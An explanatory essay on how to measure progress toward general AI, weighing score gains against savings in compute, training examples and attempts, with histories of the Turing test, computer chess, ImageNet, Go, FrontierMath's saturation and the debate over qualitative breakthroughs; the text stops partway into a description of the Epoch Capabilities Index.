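# Measuring progress toward general AI: breakthroughs, efficiency and sample gains

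## What progress in AI can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do tasks which ordinarily take human intelligence, such as translating a letter or recognising what is in a photograph. Researchers track its progress mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Because every system faces the same tasks, people can compare systems with each other and results from one year to the next. Many AI developers are aiming at general AI (AGI, for artificial general intelligence), which is AI with roughly the breadth and adaptability of human intelligence. They disagree about its exact definition and about what counts as getting closer to it.

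Suppose an AI system scores 60% on a benchmark, and its developers can make one of four improvements. A gain in score would raise the result to 80% with the same resources. A saving in computing would keep the score at 60% with a tenth of the computing. A saving in examples would let the system reach 60% after training on a tenth of the examples. A saving in attempts would let it succeed on the first try at tasks that used to take it ten. A company with a large electricity bill might prefer the saving in computing to the gain in score. All four improvements are useful, but which of them count as progress toward general AI?

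### What lies behind the 60%

What counts as progress in AI depends partly on the resources a system uses to get its score. It uses them during training, when it learns patterns from data, and during inference, when it applies those patterns to new tasks. The research group Epoch AI makes the same distinction in *GATE* (2025), its economic model of AI automation. A developer pays for training roughly once per model, but pays for inference every time someone asks the model a question.

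Training a system and running it both take compute, meaning an amount of calculation, which researchers usually count in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating point operations). So "a tenth of the computing" could mean a tenth to train the system or a tenth to run it. The compute used to run a system can vary widely without any change in its training. For example, *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (Science News, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model cost about $30 per puzzle to run on a set of visual puzzles in an efficient mode and about $3,000 per puzzle in a less efficient one.

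A training example is one item that the system learns from, say a photograph with the label "spaniel". Examples and compute are different quantities, but they come tangled together, and the clearest demonstration is in work at OpenAI by Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took the accuracy that AlexNet, an image-recognition network, had reached in 2012 on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, and worked out how much compute later networks needed to match it. Training compute, in their accounting, is a product:

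operations per photograph × photographs per pass through the data × number of passes

By 2019, a network called EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs, and each pass took half the operations. An earlier network, GoogLeNet, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took more than twice as many operations, so the overall saving was only about fourfold. Hernandez and Brown describe the drop in passes as data efficiency, though the networks still used the same number of photographs. The imaginary system's saving is a stronger achievement because it needs only a tenth as many different examples.

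An attempt is one try at one task. Attempts matter because current systems have randomness built in. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that the same system can produce wildly different results when it repeats a task, particularly a complex one with many steps. Whether needing fewer attempts raises a system's score depends on the benchmark's scoring rule. If the benchmark gives credit when any of ten attempts succeeds, the improved system still scores 60% but needs fewer attempts to get there. If the benchmark allows only one attempt, the same improvement raises the score.

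### Three positions

There are three main views about which improvements count as progress toward general AI, though few authors fit any of them exactly. On the strict view, only a new kind of ability counts. On the inclusive view, any reduction in cost or gain in performance (how well a system does a task, regardless of cost) counts. On the middle view, more efficient learning counts but lower running costs do not.

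| Improvement | Strict view | Inclusive view | Middle view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% instead of 60%, at the same cost | Only if the newly solved tasks need a new kind of ability | Counts | Counts, if nobody added training data or built-in knowledge |
| 60% with a tenth of the computing | Does not count | Counts | Does not count, unless the saving comes from better learning |
| 60% from a tenth of the examples | Does not count, unless such fast learning is itself a new ability | Counts | Counts |
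| First attempt instead of tenth | Does not count | Counts | Counts only if the earlier attempts were practice |

The case for the strict view begins with the definition of general AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. That definition doesn't include cost, and a system that can't do a task still can't do it when it costs a tenth as much to run.

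It is hard to believe that, in general, enough copies of a weak system add up to a strong one, even if the system is cheap to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If quantity of research labour could substitute for quality, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to many copies of a mediocre model.

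Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind come fairly near the strict view in practice. They propose to score systems on ten abilities, including perception, memory, reasoning and learning, and to compare each score with the range of scores from a sample of adults. Response speed is not one of the ten, and a system that became ten times cheaper to run would keep the same profile. But they don't hold the strict view, since they want evaluators to measure speed as well, arguing that a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Their profile would also show an ordinary gain in score whether or not anything new in kind had produced it.

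The strict view is most demanding on that last point. The extra 20 percentage points in the score might come from kinds of problems the system could never solve before, or from longer versions of problems it already solved. The score alone doesn't show which. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, lists as an open research problem how to design benchmarks that separate real leaps in reasoning from jumps that occur as a system approaches the maximum score on a particular test.

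Genewein and colleagues are unusually explicit that progress in AI capability includes both doing tasks that no system could do before and achieving equal outcomes with fewer computational and economic resources. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues had already argued in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (2018) for considering resources such as data and human oversight alongside performance.

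Older parts of computer science already treat gains in efficiency as progress. Hernandez and Brown give the example of sorting, where every correct algorithm produces the same ordered list, so a new one can only reduce the computation required. Quicksort was an advance even though people could already sort lists, because it takes on the order of n log n operations for a list of n items, while many other methods take on the order of n². For a million items, that is roughly twenty million operations instead of a trillion.

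Measures of progress should also account for human effort. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) argues that a given level of performance represents more progress when people did less fine-tuning to reach it. Its example is DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play a wide range of Atari video games without anyone adjusting its settings for each game.

New abilities and efficiency gains may also be harder to separate than the strict view requires. Hernandez and Brown think that matching AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, by simply enlarging DQN could easily have taken a thousand times the compute or more. On that view, AlphaGo was itself an enormous saving in compute, but nobody recorded it as one because nobody had first reached its level with a larger DQN. They conclude that new capabilities are probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they could observe.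 They make clear that this is reasoning, not measurement, and someone who holds the strict view can reply that an ability requiring a thousand times more compute than anyone can obtain is, for practical purposes, an ability nobody has. Genewein and colleagues themselves concede that although more and more compute would be enough in theory, brute force becomes unaffordable very quickly in practice, so continued improvement needs qualitative innovations.

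The middle view comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which criticizes ordinary benchmarks because developers can raise a system's score without making it any better at handling anything new. With unlimited training data, or enough knowledge built in by hand, they can reach any score they like on a given task. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have had the general ability to learn it. But a chess program may have got its skill from its programmers, in which case its play is evidence of their intelligence.

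Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks they did not know in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. The definition accounts for prior knowledge and experience but not compute (Chollet's paper discusses efficiency in computation, time and energy separately). By this standard, learning from fewer examples is the clearest progress of the four, whereas making a finished model cheaper to run does not change how it learned.

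Going from ten attempts to one is harder to classify. If the system gets feedback after each failure and adjusts, the ten attempts were practice, and needing only one means it learns faster. If the attempts were independent, like rolls of a die, the system has become more reliable, which is valuable but is not what Chollet's definition measures.

### What hangs on the choice

One consequence is that the same years look fast or slow. AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet was 79.1%, by a rule that accepts the right label among five guesses. A strict observer who watched only that level of performance from 2012 to 2019 would have recorded seven years in which nothing happened. On the inclusive view the compute it took to get there was halving about every 16 months, faster than computer chips had historically improved. (Networks also became more accurate in those years, so the strict observer had other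 things to look at.)

The gap widens over longer periods. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms together cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four each year. Over ten years that compounds to about a million, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000. They allow that this extrapolation could be wrong by some orders of magnitude, but stress that such a fall could happen even if the most advanced systems never made another breakthrough. A decade like that would count as no progress on the strict view and as a millionfold advance on the inclusive one. Judging it on the middle view would require a separate figure for how efficiently systems learn.

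Forecasts also depend on the distinction. Tadepalli asks whether AI that does AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration with no growth in computing hardware or human researchers. His model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research output it gets from a unit of compute on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers is spread ever more thinly over more tasks.

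When Tadepalli ran the model many times with different inputs, the acceleration occurred in 49% of runs. The share rose from zero in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest, and published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten. The 49% figure shouldn't carry much weight, because the model assumes that each advance in technology brings constant proportional returns and leaves out any shortage of compute for training and experiments. Still, the results seem to show a problem with both simple views, since counting only new abilities leaves out the input that matters most to this forecast, and adding everything into one total, as inclusive measures often do, hides which of the two quantities is running short.

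Tadepalli defines efficiency as output per unit of compute, so a system that does better work on a task it could already do has become more efficient. Many people would instead say it had become more capable, so two researchers could classify the same rise from 60% to 80% differently.

The choice of measure also affects what researchers get rewarded for. Chollet ranks benchmarks among the strongest drivers of research, and warns that people who optimise for a single measure take shortcuts on everything it leaves out. The winning models on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, are often too specialised to the contest to be used on the real problem behind it. Brundage suggested reporting several "states of the art" instead of one, each with its hardware, data and human input stated, but this did not become standard practice. Five years later, Hernandez and Brown found that most research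 still reported gains in performance and left others to work out efficiency. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) mentions excellent compilations of performance over time but identifies none for data efficiency.

Hernandez and Brown wanted an efficiency measure partly to give credit for new ideas that need little compute. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. A university group can't compete for records at that scale, but it can show how to reach an earlier accuracy with much less compute. Whether reviewers regard this as a contribution to AI or as routine engineering depends on which view of progress they hold.

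## Historical benchmarks and what they left uncounted

The most famous tests in AI scored how well a machine performed but didn't count most of the resources it used. People have since recovered some of that information, most of all for chess, which has decades of ratings.

### The imitation game

Alan Turing proposed his test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The machine's score is therefore the interrogator's error rate, and an error rate of 30% would have met his prediction.

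In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this version with five-minute conversations. They told GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, to play a particular kind of person, and interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual human. Without the persona, the figure was 36%. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions, got 23%, while GPT-4o, a much more capable OpenAI model, got 21%.

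A test on which GPT-4o and ELIZA score about the same must be measuring something besides intelligence. The score depends partly on the instructions and partly on the judges' ideas about how machines talk.

Turing did mention one resource, storage, and thought the machine would need about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Llama 3.1, a Meta model that interrogators took for the human 56% of the time, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up about 6,500 times as much storage as Turing estimated. Meta also trained the model on about 15 trillion word fragments, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. A person learns to hold a conversation from much less, but the test doesn't measure that difference.

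### Chess

Chess is easier to score objectively because its rules define checkmate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* dates the first published program that could play the full game to 1951 and describes fairly regular progress after that. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, 3½–2½ in a six-game match at standard tournament time controls. The match received enormous attention because many people still associated chess with general AI.

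The clock limited each side's thinking time, but not how much computing the machine could do in that time. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine, reported in *Deep Blue* (2002) that it examined an average of 126 million positions a second on 480 purpose-built chips. It judged positions by about 8,000 features, and the team, with help from grandmasters, prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand. It could also consult a database of 700,000 games by strong players. Fast hardware, good programming and human chess knowledge all contributed to the 3½–2½ win, but the score doesn't show how much each of them mattered.

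Elo ratings let researchers estimate how much of the progress in computer chess came from faster hardware and how much from better programs. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the result. A player rated 100 points higher should take about 64% of the points, and one rated 200 points higher about 76%. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected the ratings of chess programs and found that the best had gained around 50 Elo a year for four decades. She estimated what faster hardware contributed and attributed the rest to better programs. She concluded that the evidence was consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the gain.

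That "half" is uncertain. Chess programmers had a rule of thumb that doubling a processor's speed adds 60 points. If speed doubles every two years, hardware supplies 30 of the 50 points gained each year. Grace also reports experiments from the 1970s in which Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other. Each extra level of search (looking one move further ahead) added about 200 points among weaker programs. A level took roughly a sixfold increase in speed, so each doubling added nearly 80 points. When the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved to better machines in 2008, its programs gained 120 points on average. After subtracting the likely effects of extra processor cores and a new operating system, Grace attributed only 0 to 30 of those points to the doubled speed. These estimates would put hardware's share anywhere from almost nothing to more than three quarters.

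Better programs certainly helped. On equivalent hardware, version 4.1 of the program Rybka rated about 200 points above version 1.1, the best of 2006. An older estimate by Levy and Newborn attributed so much of the improvement between 1978 and 1989 to hardware that it left none for better programming, which Grace finds implausible. She also found that the effects of hardware and software are hard to separate in a large jump on the Swedish list at the end of 2008, because its managers introduced new hardware and a new version of Rybka at about the same time.

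Later estimates vary. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) attributed to computing power between 49% and 94% of the improvement in chess, Go and three practical fields, including weather prediction. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) instead measured the gain from better software by slowing a modern chess program to the speed of old machines. He estimated that it could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer, and that better programs had cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 100.

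*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes a rating list led by Stockfish 14, which examined about 37 million positions per move. Deep Blue, with three minutes a move, examined about 23 billion, or some 600 times as many. Stockfish 14 was rated 3,745, and Kasparov around 2,800. The two rating scales are only loosely comparable, and programs count positions differently, but the correction for these differences would have to be very large to make the software's contribution look small.

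The answers vary so much partly because "how much came from hardware?" can mean several things. Say a new program is 600 points stronger than an old one on the same machine. If every doubling of speed gives the old program 60 points, it needs ten doublings to catch up, or about a thousand times the computing power. If each doubling gives only 30 points, it needs twenty, or about a million times. Belle's gains per level did shrink as the program got stronger. So software progress looks much larger when measured by running an old program on a modern computer than by running a modern program on an old one.

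Chess progress is also hard to divide cleanly between hardware and software. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposed matches between engines at different levels of computing to find out how much of newer programs' advantage is general and how much comes from suiting bigger machines. It also points out that people used large computers to produce some of the knowledge in modern programs, including their opening books and endgame tables. When such a program runs on a laptop, the benefit of that earlier computing is counted as better software.

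Whether progress was speeding up depends on the scale. If a program's speed keeps doubling, its Elo rating rises in a straight line while the number of positions it examines grows exponentially. Grace argues more generally that when progress slows by one measure, it always accelerates by some other.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought the field had measured the wrong thing. Researchers used to call chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed to study heredity. In *AI as Sport* (1997), published a few weeks after the Deep Blue match, McCarthy wrote that chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had bred fruit flies for racing: "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He thought champion-level play was possible with vastly less computation than Deep Blue used. He wanted tournaments to severely limit computing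 power so that programs could win only through better ideas, which would have made chess a test of efficiency.

### Photographs and Go

ImageNet replaced the opponent with an answer key. Its yearly contest, which ran from 2010 until 2017, gave entrants about 1.2 million photographs labelled with 1,000 categories and then tested them on new ones. In 2012 AlexNet, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto, got 15.3% wrong with five guesses per photograph. The runner-up got 26.2% wrong. (The 79.1% accuracy that Hernandez and Brown used as their yardstick is lower than AlexNet's 84.7% because it belongs to a later copy of a single network, and the contest entry combined seven.)

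AlexNet was a neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connections adjust during training. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) calls it the widely acknowledged start of the shift to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

Two of the seven networks had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection, some 15 million photographs. Without those two the error was 16.4%, and a single network without the extra photographs managed 18.2%. The extra data and networks together therefore lowered the error by about three percentage points, and the single network already had most of the eleven-point lead. That is decent evidence of a better method. But the ranking did not account for the large labelled collection the method needed, which tens of thousands of paid online workers had put together, or for the graphics chips it needed to finish training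 in under a week.

The jump in Go was even larger, at least to people who followed the game. Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a handicap of one extra piece that the weaker player puts on the board at the start. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 with no handicap.

AlphaGo had first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in strong players' games, and then improved by playing against itself. During the match it ran on 48 of Google's specialised AI chips. It also took more labour than Go programs usually did. Twenty people signed DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, whereas individuals, pairs or university groups wrote most of the programs in Grace's survey. A year later DeepMind trained a new version, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games, and it beat the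 version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. Learning without human examples was arguably a more interesting advance than the gain in playing strength, but a match score measures only playing strength.

### The AI effect

The AI effect, a term already in use when AlphaGo won, is the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of the field, that each time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, critics said that it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler usually gets the credit for the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but he later said that he had defined intelligence, rather than AI, as whatever machines haven't done yet.

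Many AI researchers see this as moving the goalposts, and they are partly right. People had said beforehand that chess needed general intelligence. Newell, Shaw and Simon, three founders of the field, wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored of chess. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

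But I don't see what else he should have done.

He had predicted what a chess champion would be like, and Deep Blue showed that he was wrong. Its chips could only generate and evaluate chess positions, and IBM could not have set it to play checkers without rebuilding much of it. It is reasonable to think less of a test when a machine passes without the ability the test was supposed to require.

One way to decide between the two explanations is to look at what else the winning system can do. Deep Blue and AlphaGo each played one game, so their critics were right that neither had shown general ability. AlexNet is a less clear case, because other researchers could reuse much of what it had learned for other visual tasks. The complaint about goalposts is stronger when the system is a language model like GPT-4.5, which can write programs and translate letters as well as play the imitation game.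 Critics can still make the separate and good objection that the game is a poor test, citing ELIZA's 23%.

Deep Blue was still an achievement because it did something no machine had done before, even though chess turned out not to need general intelligence. After 1997, people could infer less from a chess result about a machine's other abilities.

### Leaderboards

Matches against champions are rare and expensive, and most researchers needed a test they could use every week. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces modern benchmarking to DARPA, the American military research agency, which had the authority and money to make researchers work on common tasks. Modern benchmarking combines these tasks with a scoring rule, separate data for training and evaluation, and a public leaderboard. In the late 1980s David Aha, then a graduate student, began to distribute many datasets over the internet.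 According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), using datasets as benchmarks then became central to applied machine learning and remained so for decades.

Single benchmark scores became a common standard because people could use them without agreeing on anything else. A reviewer could compare two methods without understanding either. The scores also helped researchers outside the mainstream. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a lot of stigma around deep learning. He thinks it might have taken many more years to win people over without striking results on a benchmark they broadly understood.

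Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmark scores later narrowed the field. As *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises their case, several approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after the deep-learning boom of around 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to the benchmarks, because deep-learning models reliably score higher when developers make them bigger, so a leaderboard that ranks only accuracy favours them. If researchers need a record score to publish in a prestigious venue, their safest option is to make a small improvement to a proven method.

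It is hard to know how much weight to put on this. The rival methods may have faded mainly because they were worse, which is what a benchmark should reveal. But a leaderboard can't show that they were worse per unit of computing or per training example if it doesn't record how much computing and data each method used.

Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read 100 highly cited papers and noted what each one presented as a merit. 96% of the papers cited performance and 84% cited efficiency. However, they usually valued efficiency because it let a method handle larger datasets or models, and seldom because it saved resources or made the work possible for people with less money.

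Benchmark rankings are also less reliable than they look. *Position* (2026), a critique of benchmark-centred research, cites evidence that the top-ranked model often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method. Random variation between training runs can be larger than the improvement a paper reports. Grace warned in 2013 that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, particularly when people use the measures to guide their work, so progress on well-defined scores will tend to overestimate the progress people care about.

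### FrontierMath and saturation

A leaderboard stops being useful when the top systems all score near the maximum, which researchers call saturation. Several mathematics benchmarks have saturated. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years ago OpenAI's researchers were elated when a model scored 55% on a set of school problems on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By 2023 the company's best model could solve the same problems easily.

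Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 as a test meant to last longer. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its original, unpublished problems, and leading models solved under 2% of them. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, most of them written by professors and postdoctoral researchers. The best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), recounts this history.

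Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on the 48 problems that Epoch had kept private. Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* put GPT-5.2 Pro at 31%, or 15 of the 48, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put GPT-5.4 Pro at 38%.

Then FrontierMath's answer key turned out to have mistakes. OpenAI found more errors than it expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI began an audit in which two AI models flagged suspicious problems and mathematicians checked them. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that, as of June 2026, Epoch had addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43.

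Nineteen of the original 50 problems contained errors. If every error had caused Epoch to reject a correct answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. The true ceiling was probably higher, since some errors may not have changed the answer, but the old and new scores still shouldn't be treated as a single trend. On the corrected set, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported. Some of the increase from 38% to 75% came from correcting the test.

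In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Epoch's Tier 4, equivalent to 40 of the 41 private problems. It also solved the only problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated. Tier 4 can be saturated even though the model scored below 100%, because Epoch counts a problem as solved if any model has solved it on any attempt.

OpenAI's role in FrontierMath is a worry because it paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI concedes in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the contributing mathematicians did not know about the arrangement. However, the available scores don't suggest that access helped. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that it could not.

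Tier 4's main omission is the reasoning behind an answer. A model gets one point for the correct final answer and doesn't have to prove anything, so it can sometimes guess from a pattern in numerical experiments. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had answered as of August 2026. A model has $300 and 72 hours for each question, and must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved 5, but the total bill was over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

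The score is low partly because writing proofs in Lean takes a lot of work. OpenAI's 18-page proof about another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines when people translated it into Lean, largely because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relied on. So a model could find the right approach and still run out of money before completing the proof in Lean.

The newest results come from outside any benchmark. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all from an unreleased model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, but that OpenAI did not give the computing time for each problem or the prompts it used. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating claims that a single agent solved problems in one go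 as unverified until others can run the model.

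## When an advance is a qualitative breakthrough

AI models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 in fourteen months, but it is hard to say how much closer that brought general AI. Some critics think benchmark scores could keep rising for decades without producing it. They think the field needs a qualitative breakthrough, an advance that brings a new kind of ability or a new principle rather than just more of an existing ability.

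### The monkey and the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, accused its optimists of a "first-step fallacy". *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) credits the term to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to take early success as a sign that the whole project will succeed, when there may be a serious obstacle further on. Dreyfus writes that climbing a hill is no assurance of reaching the sky. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the claims of AI researchers to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*).

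A monkey climbing a tree does get closer to the moon. A graph of its altitude would show steady gains until it reached the top, but it wouldn't show that going further takes a rocket. Benchmark scores could likewise rise steadily without showing that general AI requires a different approach.

But the argument doesn't show that AI researchers are in the same position as the monkey. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds, and sixteen years of improvements led to a non-stop crossing of the Atlantic. Anyone who had compared the brothers to the monkey would have been wrong. So a critic who applies the fallacy to AI has to say what current AI research is missing.

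Dreyfus had a mixed record of identifying which abilities would require a qualitative breakthrough. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his claim that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots were playing it by the 1980s, and in 2024 one from Google DeepMind beat every beginner it faced. His claim about common sense has held up much better.

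Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, also thinks common sense is the main obstacle. By this she means the basic knowledge infants have about space, time, causes and other people, and the ability to use it in new situations. She argues that people overrate progress partly because they judge difficulty by human standards. Complex mathematics, chess, Go and translation turned out to be relatively easy for machines, while holding a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement were hard.

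This affects which 2026 results count against her. The saturation of FrontierMath doesn't, because she had already put mathematics on the easy side. The imitation game is better evidence, since conversation was on her hard side and GPT-4.5 did so well at it. She also used self-driving cars as an example of a failed forecast. Companies now sell rides in driverless cars, but the cars arrived years late, and there are far fewer than the 10 million predicted in one headline for 2020.

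Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks the missing piece is a world model, an internal model of how the physical world behaves that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. In September 2026 he still called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, like those in algebra and computer programs. He argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that making networks bigger would not make them reliable. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*.

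Their opponents reply that bigger models and ordinary engineering have repeatedly produced abilities that somebody had said would need a new idea. Common sense is one example. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing it with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The system must say what is too big. The answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase if "big" becomes "small", so grammar alone can't determine it. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, Marcus among them, reported in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that language models had passed 90% on these sentences by 2019. They concluded that the test was weaker than it looked, not that the models had common sense.

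In a 2022 interview, LeCun made a prediction that is easier to check. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so a model trained on text would never learn this, however powerful. By 2023, GPT-4 could answer correctly when asked what happens to the object. LeCun's case was stronger for video. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes IntPhys 2, a Meta benchmark that tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically plausible. The best models did only slightly better than chance.

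Benchmark scores have kept rising since 2022, so they don't show the wall Marcus described. Current systems often write and run programs while they work on a problem, and in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) he claimed this as the combination of neural networks and symbolic methods he had proposed as a remedy. If he is right, the field did need a new idea and adopted it. Rising scores can't show whether he is right, because they would look the same either way.

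### Three tests for a breakthrough

People who disagree about whether an advance was a breakthrough are often applying different tests.

One test is whether the new system can do a task that older systems could not do with any amount of computing, time or attempts. This comes closest to the ordinary meaning of a new ability, but researchers can only show that older systems failed with the amounts that were tried. That is why Hernandez and Brown could only guess that an enlarged DQN would have matched AlphaGo.

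Another test is whether the advance breaks a trend. Researchers extrapolate from past results to predict the next one, then compare the prediction with the actual result. The break can be a sudden jump or a sustained increase in the rate of progress. This test requires numerical results but no understanding of how the system works.

The last test is whether the system works on a new principle. People have to judge this by looking inside, and they often disagree, since most new ideas have ancestors. (The same problem affects efficiency, where researchers dispute whether a few inventions account for most of the gains.)

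The first reasoning models show how the tests can give conflicting results. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. It had trained them to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as correct answers.

OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reported results on a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 12% and o1 solved 74%. The gain is large, but GPT-4o could already solve some of these problems, and it might have solved more with more attempts. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. So it isn't clear that o1 meets the test for a qualitative breakthrough, which is doing something earlier models couldn't do with any amount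 of compute.

It is also unclear whether o1 used a new principle. Researchers had been prompting models to reason step by step since at least 2022, and DeepMind had used reinforcement learning in AlphaGo. OpenAI combined the two on a large scale and showed that scores kept rising as the model spent longer reasoning. One could reasonably call that either a new way of turning computing into performance or a good use of two old methods.

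Trends give the clearest "yes", although the details are messier than the headline.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark usually saturates too soon to show a trend in general capability. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who took different tests.

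Each model gets one number for its capability. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty and another, its slope, for how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The predicted score is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

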